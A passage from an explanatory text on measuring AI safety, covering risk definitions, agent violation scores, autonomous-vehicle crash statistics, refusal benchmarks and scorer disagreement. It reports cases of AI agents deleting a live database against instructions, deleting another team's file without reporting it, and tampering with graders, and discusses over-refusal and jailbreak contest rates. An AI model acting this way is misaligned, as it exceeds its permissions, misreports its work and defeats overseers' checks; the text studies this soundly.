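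An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which its expected success rate, averaged across tasks, is 80%. The agent might succeed in about 80% of runs on every task of that length, or it might always solve 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest. The horizon is the same in both cases, but repeating a failed task helps only in the first.

The horizons also apply to well-specified software tasks that a program can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's METR-style figures are converted from another index of model capability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a company should expect a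 much shorter horizon on its own work than on the benchmark.

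## Safety as a low risk of harm

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still unsafe, because it may do the same harmful thing on every run. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so to judge an agent's safety we need to know how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

### Probability and severity

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios. The X-ray classifier from earlier sections is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 patients with sharp images, and its list might look like this:

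| Scenario | Patients per 1,000 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 120 | Unnecessary antibiotics |
| Missed mild pneumonia | 70 | Slower recovery |
| Missed severe pneumonia | 10 | Possible death |

A rival that is wrong about only 150 patients but misses 30 severe cases has a lower failure rate and is more dangerous.

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence". They call the common definition, probability times consequence, misleading because it treats a rare disaster as equal to frequent minor damage. They draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They also add to their list of scenarios an entry for everything that nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability from the experience so far without such an event. Neural networks make this entry more important than it is for most systems, because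 their errors are hard to foresee.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Regulators and standards committees often decide how much risk is tolerable. Aviation authorities sort failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and set a target probability for each. Rabanser and colleagues give the target for catastrophic failures as less than one per billion flight hours. Because each class has its own limit, a low rate of minor failures can't offset a high rate of catastrophic ones.

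The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, sets requirements for the development process instead. As Borg and colleagues explain, engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. They combine the ratings into a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, and they shouldn't accept it if they could get the same benefits with less risk. By this reasoning, a classifier that misses ten severe cases per 1,000 patients could be acceptable in a clinic with no radiologist but unacceptable in a hospital where a radiologist could read every image within the hour.

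### Harmful but reliable, unreliable but harmless

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old files every night, and the old files include the only copies of patients' records. An agent that carries out this instruction without error is reliable by any measure in the previous three sections, but it does serious harm.

A warehouse robot might instead be unreliable but safe. Its camera software fails several times a day, but each time the robot stops until someone restarts it, and nobody is hurt. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly can cause a crash.

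Whether a failure is harmless therefore depends on what surrounds the software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can establish it by examining one component. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal. Following its requirements, the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and the accident came from the way they interacted.

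Leveson's argument applies directly to agents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The model could not have done this without permission to change the database. A safety score for a model alone is therefore incomplete, although it can still reveal a tendency that the rest of the system has to contain. Borg and colleagues recommend designs for cars that provide such containment, including a "safety cage", separate software that monitors a neural network and can take over from it.

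### A safety score for agents

Rabanser and colleagues combine how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work with how bad the violations are:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The team sets the rules in advance. On the airline benchmark, for example, the agent must verify a customer's identity and refund the right amount. GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts.

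Two very different agents can get the same score:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 1% | 4% |
| Severity of each violation | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Safety score | 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 |
| High-severity violations in 10,000 tasks | 100 | 0 |

Agent A might give strangers access to customers' accounts 100 times, while agent B makes 400 small mistakes that staff can correct. Most airlines would choose B. Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick for multiplying probability by severity, but Kaplan and Garrick warn against this formula. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the violation rate and the severity separately, which is enough to tell A from B. It would not be enough to describe an agent with both mild and severe violations, because the severity figure is an average.

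The tie also depends on the severity weights, which make a high-severity violation only four times as bad as a low-severity one. If a low-severity violation counted as 0.01, agent B would score 0.9996. Every high-severity violation counts as 1.0, so exposing one customer's data could count as much as exposing a million customers' data.

A small calculation supports the team's decision to leave this score out of the overall reliability score. Suppose agent A scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions. Including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its average to about 0.85, even though it commits a severe violation in one task out of 100. Treating safety as a constraint avoids this, because an agent that breaks the limit fails regardless of its other scores. The team leaves the choice of limit to the organisation that uses the agent.

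In Rabanser and colleagues' tests on the airline benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare. But each agent made only 130 runs. If an agent commits a severe violation once in 1,000 runs, a test of that size has only about a 12% chance of including one. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model that judges the runs can make mistakes.

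A violation also does not always cause harm. In one of their examples, an agent skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder. Counting this as a violation is sensible because the next caller could be an impostor.

### Cost limits in reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning has a similar definition of safety. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Besides a reward for doing the task, the designers specify a cost for unwanted events such as collisions. In the most common formulation, the program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

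expected total cost per run ≤ limit

With a limit of 25 on average cost, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 2,000 in the hundredth counts as safe, because its average is 20. A policy with a cost of 24 in every run also passes but scores slightly worse. Stricter definitions separate the two policies. In the table, the 100 runs represent the first policy's long-run behaviour.

| A policy is safe if | 0 in 99 runs, 2,000 in one | 24 in every run |
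|---|---|---|
| Its average cost is at most 25 | Passes (20) | Passes (24) |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 25 | Passes (1%) | Passes (0%) |
| The worst 5% of runs cost at most 25 on average | Fails (400) | Passes (24) |
| No run costs more than 25 | Fails | Passes |
| No run has any cost | Fails | Fails |

The second definition limits how often a run exceeds 25 but not by how much, so the first policy would meet it even if its bad run reached two million. The third uses the average of the worst few per cent of runs, which Chan and colleagues also used to measure reliability.

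A limit on the average is reasonable for costs that add up, such as wear on a robot's tyres. A company buying tyres would rather pay 2,000 once in 100 runs than 24 on every run. If the cost stands for injuries, a limit on the average lets many harmless runs offset a disaster, so one of the last three definitions would be better.

The stricter definitions are harder to check. A policy that causes a disaster in 1% of its runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without one, and would then appear harmless. No number of test runs can show that harm will never occur. A guarantee needs a mathematical proof or separate software that blocks dangerous actions, and both rely on an accurate description of the environment. Forbidding all harm can also leave a robot with no safe option except to stand still, so studies also need to report the reward.

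A program may also cause harm while it is still learning. A policy can satisfy every definition in the table even if it caused thousands of collisions during training. These collisions hardly matter in a simulator, but they matter a great deal if the robot learns in a real warehouse.

### Infractions and disengagements

Researchers who test driving software in a simulator usually count infractions, such as collisions and running red lights. The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, originally multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finished the route but hit a pedestrian scored 50, the same as a car that stopped halfway without an infraction. A car that finished but ran two red lights scored 49. This score combines progress and safety, so a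 reader interested in safety needs the separate infraction counts.

One measure used on real roads is the number of disengagements, the times when a test car's software hands control to the human driver or the driver takes over. For years, California required companies to report disengagements and test mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these reports can't be used to rank companies by safety, because companies chose their own routes and vehicles and their reporting practices differed. The state's motor vehicle department also says the reports are not comparisons between companies.

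The measure can even reward the wrong behaviour, because a test driver who takes over early makes the test safer but adds a disengagement to the company's record. It also doesn't apply to a car without a human driver, since nobody is there to take over. California has since adopted rules that require broader safety reports, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Crash counts measure harm more directly, but they have similar problems. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Lin and colleagues point out that several reports may describe the same crash, that early reports may be incomplete, and that the data don't include mileage. Mileage matters because a company with ten times as many cars will probably have more crashes even if each car is safer.

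### Crashes per mile against human drivers

Dividing crashes by miles solves the last problem, but the human crash rate used for comparison must still count the same kinds of crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the July paper behind the IIHS figures in an earlier section, had to make the two counts comparable. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged from the written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have done so in only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, which came from several companies.

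Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, a 68% reduction. With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

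These figures count every crash regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. A measure of harm should count both kinds of crash, because a car that brakes abruptly can contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits it.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which focuses on more severe outcomes and uses data up to June 2026. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance at the benchmark rate. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes in general, it also assumes that people fail to report 32% of them.

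Several of these choices are open to dispute, so it helps to see how much they matter:

| Comparison | Published reduction | With a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 68% | About 61% if more incidents count as reportable |
| Injury crashes, Waymo | 82% | About 74% without the correction for unreported human crashes |
| Insurance claims for injuries | 92% against all drivers | 90% against drivers of the newest cars |

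In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a language model classified 26.8% of a similar set of crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. The 61% figure assumes that Waymo's count would rise in the same proportion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes the study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurance figures come from. None of these choices comes close to removing the difference.

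The results differ more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two results cover different years and kinds of crashes, and Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes raise its human benchmark. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. A measure of harm should include the injuries prevented by having nobody in the car. But preventing injuries this way is not evidence that the car drives well,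 and a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver should give more weight to the crashes of occupied cars.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. A comparison with only sober, attentive drivers would be reasonable, but Waymo says that nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. The average of all drivers is the right baseline for measuring the effect of replacing today's drivers, but it is too lenient for someone whose alternative is a careful taxi driver.

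Lin and colleagues observe that the company with the best data on a system also has an interest in the result. The IIHS study reduces this problem because outsiders judged the crashes, but they still relied on Waymo for its mileage and on companies for the crash descriptions. Those descriptions can omit important facts. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed gave no sign of the deployment, and the language model classified those crashes as not reportable.

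A lower crash rate than human drivers does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to decide what is "safe enough". The company makes that judgement before each software release, using a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. By Kaplan and Garrick's reasoning, whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. A robotaxi could be an acceptable risk for someone who would otherwise drive home tired, but a poor choice for someone who could take a safer train.

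## Safety as refusing harmful requests

Car safety can be measured by counting crashes, because a crash leaves evidence and companies must report it. Harm from a chatbot's answer is harder to trace, so researchers test language models by sending them requests they ought to refuse, such as requests for help with fraud, and counting how often the models comply. Many claims that a language model is safe are based on such tests.

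### From prompts to a rate

A refusal benchmark has four steps:

1. Researchers collect a set of prompts and sort them into categories of harm. Many take the categories from AI companies' usage policies.
2. The model under test responds to every prompt.
3. A scorer labels each response safe or unsafe. It consists of a judge, usually another language model, together with the judge's instructions and a threshold for how bad a response must be to count as unsafe.
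4. The researchers report the share of responses with one of the labels.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeed. These attempts usually use prompts worded to get around the model's refusals. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

A model's refusal rate and attack success rate may not add up to 100%, even on the same prompts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives vague or wrong answers to 25, and gives useful help with 15. Its refusal rate is 60%. Its attack success rate is 40% if the scorer counts any response other than a refusal as a success, but 15% if the scorer counts only useful help.

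The attack success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per participant. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, includes results from contests in which people try to make models misbehave. In one set of results, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once.

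On the same tracker, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 10 times would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^10), and someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some requests may never work, but the single-attempt rate is still a poor guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that organisations' results are hard to compare because they allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges.

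### The model that refuses everything

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" gets the best possible safety scores, a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 0%, even though it is useless. To detect unnecessary refusals, researchers also send the model harmless prompts, often ones that resemble harmful requests, such as how to kill a computer process.

The table shows four invented models. The last column is the average of two rates: harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered.

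| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cautious | 98% | 30% | 84% |
| Permissive | 88% | 5% | 91.5% |

A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing get the same average, which seems right for a test of judgement. The permissive model gets a higher average than the cautious one, but that ranking depends on giving the two rates equal weight.

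Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that each model's error rates stay the same in ordinary use. Out of 100,000 requests, the cautious model answers 2 harmful ones and refuses 29,970 harmless ones. The permissive model answers 12 harmful ones and refuses 4,995 harmless ones. The cautious model prevents 10 harmful answers but refuses about 25,000 more harmless requests, or 2,500 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade-off is absurd if the harmful answers are rude jokes, but it may be justified if they are workable instructions for a biological weapon.

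Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures both sides of this balance. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. It is harder for a model to score well on a combined index by refusing everything, but a buyer with an unusual tolerance for one kind of error still needs the rate for each kind.

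Measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and others that the same model refused between 13% and 58% of requests, depending on the over-refusal benchmark. Prompts that closely resemble harmful ones will produce more refusals than ordinary requests, so none of these figures shows how often a typical user is refused unnecessarily. Specialists can also disagree about whether a borderline request is harmless, so refusing it can lower a model's score on one benchmark and raise it on another.

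### What 210 benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of safety benchmarks. It covers 210, including tests of refusal, bias and toxic language, and sorts them by how well people already understood the risk each one tests for.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with predefined triggers such as fixed prompts | 170 | 81% |
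| Expected, but not yet fully understood | 33 | 16% |
| Documented in other research, but rarely treated as a safety matter | 5 | 2% |
| Unforeseen | 2 | 1% |

The third row includes distribution shift, which robustness researchers have studied for years. Its near absence from safety benchmarks is a gap, since a model that refuses a request in the wording of the test may not refuse it in an unfamiliar setting. The last row is a less serious criticism than it appears, because benchmark designers normally have to decide in advance what to look for. Yu and colleagues point to a few projects that did produce unexpected findings, for instance by having language models write large numbers of new tests or by letting several models interact. Such exploration is valuable, but its results are harder to compare between models than scores on a fixed test.

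The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, use a pass or fail rate as their main or only metric. Such a rate leaves out severity, so writing an insult counts the same as helping with a weapon. Separate rates for each category would reduce the problem, but some benchmarks report a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those 36 justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason. Without a justification, a reader can't know whether the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

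About two-thirds of the benchmarks (143) test single exchanges, whereas many people use chatbots in long conversations. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as approximate, but an error of a few benchmarks would not change that share much.

### Weighting refusals by how common requests are

A benchmark may contain as many prompts about self-harm as about sexual content, although people send chatbots far more of one than the other. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

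calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

The result estimates how often a request of that type arrives and gets an answer. The published example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with each type's share of requests, estimated from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the example's four printed results do not follow from the formula.

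| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed result, per million requests | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,000 |

For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, and for sexual content 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. The correction changes which category is largest. Violence is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content in the printed figures, but sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence in the recalculated ones. The example's general point still holds, since the model refuses over 80% of the prompts in every category but the frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

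The formula holds only if the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts. This is doubtful because benchmark designers often write blatantly harmful requests, while many real ones are ambiguous or harmless. For example, a request for help with a love scene in a novel may fall into the "sexual content" category without being harmful.

Severity is also still missing. If answering a self-harm request does more than about 800 times as much harm as answering a sexual one, self-harm is the more serious problem despite its low frequency. Yu and colleagues include severity in a separate calculation about copyright claims against a medium-sized platform using GPT-4 Turbo. They estimate that 1% of queries are relevant attempts, the model fails on 0.6% of those, and 0.2% of failures lead to legal action. With 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591, the expected cost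 is about $14,000 a year. They offer this as a rough illustration, and it is probably too high, because the 1% covers attempts of every kind, not just those about copyright. The benchmark supplies only one of the inputs, the 0.6% failure rate.

Weighting by use can also produce the wrong measure for the decision at hand. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers who have attempted suicide. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm was 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use it, with an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month against 2,300. Per conversation, the estimated harm is higher for Claude Sonnet 5. A health agency deciding which company to call first needs the total, whereas a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation. Counting refusals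 is also of limited use here, because a flat refusal would be a poor response to a teenager in distress.

### The same responses under different scorers

In a study published in November 2026, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the prompts from that of the scorer by scoring five benchmarks' prompts with every benchmark's scorer, for 25 combinations. All five benchmarks draw their categories from major AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to measure the same thing.

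The study tested 13 open models, which anyone can download. Four were widely used general models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Three were versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were popular versions with further training, some of it for finance or medicine. Each model responded once to each prompt, and all five scorers judged that same response, so any difference between scorers on a given prompt set comes from the scoring.

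The results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how large that difference can be.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | About 29% |
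| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

Depending on the judge, a company could truthfully describe these responses as 97% unsafe or 88% safe. The extreme 97% figure comes from a small model, ChatGLM2-6B, which marks nearly everything unsafe whichever prompts it gets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this judge out of comparisons that required telling models apart. Without it, the unsafe rate still ranges from 12% to 45%.

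StrongREJECT labels more of these responses unsafe than HarmEval does, even though it looks for specific and convincing answers, which sounds like a harder condition to meet than HarmEval's test of whether an answer raises an ethical concern. The descriptions in the table are therefore a poor guide to how strict each benchmark is. Both benchmarks use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the difference must come from the instructions, the scale or the threshold.

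Features unrelated to harm also affect judges' verdicts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises before giving harmful help might therefore score better than one that gives the same help without apologising.

### Scorers against prompts

To compare the two sources of disagreement, Khan and Hadfield-Menell held the prompts fixed, changed the scorer and measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied. They then held the scorer fixed and changed the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. A model with unsafe rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% under four scorers would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

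They reasonably call this comparison suggestive. Changing the scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which is close to an even split, and the result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Five benchmarks are also a small sample, and another five might have more varied prompts or more similar scorers. The safer conclusion is that the scorer can matter as much as the prompts, although papers often treat it as a technical detail. The design doesn't show which part of the scorer is responsible, because it changes the judge, instructions and threshold together.

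Among the scorers, JailbreakBench's results varied least when the prompts changed, with a standard deviation of 0.056, and StrongREJECT's varied most, with 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the steadiness of JailbreakBench to its strict threshold and clear instructions. It may also be partly because a scorer that rarely labels anything unsafe has little room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is also very steady, near 100% on every prompt set, but it is nearly useless for comparing models.

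How designers choose prompts also affects agreement. The scorers agreed most about responses to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which ask for specific things that a text answer could provide. They agreed least about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which an older toxicity filter had selected for offensive wording. Offensive wording doesn't determine what a harmful answer would contain, so the scorers could disagree more.

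### Which rankings and categories hold up

A buyer may care more about which model is safer than about the exact unsafe rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest). The models at either end hardly changed rank. Google's Gemma 2 stayed between 11th and 13th in every condition, and two of the three models whose tendency to refuse had been removed stayed between 1st and 4th.

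The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One finance model moved across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A bank that chose between specialised models based on one benchmark could easily have made the opposite choice with another. Some of this movement is expected, because models with similar unsafe rates can swap places after a small change. The choice between such models matters less, so a report should give the rates along with the ranks.

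Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether a category score, such as the one for privacy, measures what it is named for. If it does, the privacy scores from two benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order. They should also agree more with each other than either does with its own benchmark's scores for fraud or malware. These two comparisons provide the convergent and discriminant evidence on Jacobs and Wallach's list. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

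| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
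| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories meet the condition, three of them by less than 0.01. Margins that small mean little with only 13 models, so the malware category is not meaningfully worse than the physical harm category. The large gap is between the last three rows and the rest. A model's rank on privacy reflects the benchmark more than how the model handles privacy.

The high correlations also call for some caution. Models that refuse almost nothing will rank near the bottom in any category on any benchmark, which raises the correlations. They could be lower in a comparison restricted to models that a company might realistically use.

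The scorers disagree over privacy and politics partly because they set different thresholds for harm. Many responses in these categories explain how something works without giving usable steps, or decline the request and then discuss the topic. One scorer counts the explanation as harmful, while another requires practical detail. The categories may also differ in content, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched them by name and "privacy" can cover different things in two benchmarks. They describe this part of the study as exploratory and recommend human review or several benchmarks for claims about such categories.

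The models in the study are much smaller than today's leading models, so its percentages don't apply to them. Leading models probably still present the same problem with scorers, because it comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful help. Their long, qualified answers may also be harder to classify.

### How agents behave on ordinary tasks

A refusal benchmark tests what a model does when the user asks for something harmful, but an agent can also do harm when the request is innocent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which someone asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Refusing the request would have been wrong, and even a perfect refusal rate would not show whether an agent avoids this kind of failure.

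Gray Swan's tracker, which launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that grades their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

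The tracker lists cheating separately from resistance to misuse, and three of its newest reports include both.

| Model | Gave way on chemical weapons, per attempt | Gave way on biological weapons, per attempt | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 4 Neon complied with requests for help with biological weapons about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but cheated ten times as often. The columns also have different denominators. A rate of 2.9% is the chance that a hostile user succeeds in one attempt, and most users are not hostile. A rate of 0.8% applies to people who ask for ordinary work, although Gray Swan probably chose scenarios with more opportunities to cheat than a typical task.

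The cheating rate has the same weakness as the refusal rate, because an agent that declined every task would never cheat. The cheating rate therefore needs to appear next to the share of tasks the agent completes honestly. Like a pass rate, it doesn't measure how severe each failure is.

Faisal reports that each variant ran five times and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is too wide to rank the leading models precisely, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

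Cheating is also hard to count, because it has to be detected first. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, a British government institute that tests AI systems, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses a language model to check the records of each run for cheating, and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people check every case that its own tool found, but warns that its figures show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model that hides its cheating well could therefore score better than one that cheats less often but openly.

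Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data and distort the scores, but this means outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are a fair sample of agents' work. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### The case for keeping these benchmarks

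Given these problems, refusal benchmarks arguably do more harm than good. Yu and colleagues warn that a strong score can create a false sense of security. Developers can also train a model to refuse the kinds of prompts in popular tests, which raises its score without necessarily reducing harm.

The benchmarks are still useful. A bad result is informative even when a good one isn't, because a model that gives detailed help with a serious crime has a fault that its developer can try to fix. Yu and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks reveal vulnerabilities and have clearly helped the field. The extremes of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings are also stable, so a single benchmark can usually distinguish a model that refuses almost nothing from one that refuses reliably, which is enough for some decisions.

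Many weaknesses in these measurements also matter less when a developer compares two versions of one model. Suppose a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scorer give an unsafe rate of 4% before an update and 15% after it. The true rates might be half or double these figures, but the update has probably changed how the model handles these prompts, and someone should read the responses before the new version is released. The comparison is useful as long as the update hasn't also changed the style of the answers in a way that misleads the scorer.

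Benchmarks are a better first check than the alternatives. Waiting for reports of harm means letting the harm happen, and most users who obtain dangerous help have no reason to report it. Reading every response by hand is more accurate for difficult cases but too slow for thousands of prompts and a new model every few weeks. Ulurmak and Kurban call benchmarks indispensable and conclude that benchmark scores remain useful evidence, provided readers consider how the tests work.

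Better reporting would help and would take little extra work. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for the judge model and its version, the instructions, the scale, the threshold and evidence that the judge works on current models' responses. If the responses were also published, readers could score them with a different scorer and check whether the claim still holds. Publishing them is reasonable for most categories, but responses about weapons could spread information that the model should have withheld, so outside auditors would need private access to those.

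## Whether a good score in one sense predicts a good score in another

If a vendor publishes only a classifier's robust accuracy, a hospital may hope to infer from it how well the classifier handles blurred X-rays or how well calibrated it is. Researchers can check whether one measure predicts another by testing many models on both and comparing the two rankings.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties,

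rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose researchers test five classifiers.

| Classifier | Sharp images | Blurred images | New hospital | Lost to blur | Lost at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 81% | 85% | 14 points | 10 points |
| Q | 90% | 82% | 72% | 8 points | 18 points |
| R | 80% | 68% | 71% | 12 points | 9 points |
| S | 70% | 64% | 55% | 6 points | 15 points |
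| T | 60% | 50% | 48% | 10 points | 12 points |

Ranked by accuracy, the classifiers come in the same order on both tests, except that P and Q swap first and second place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ranked by points lost, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is −0.8, so the classifiers that lose the fewest points to blur tend to lose the most to the move.

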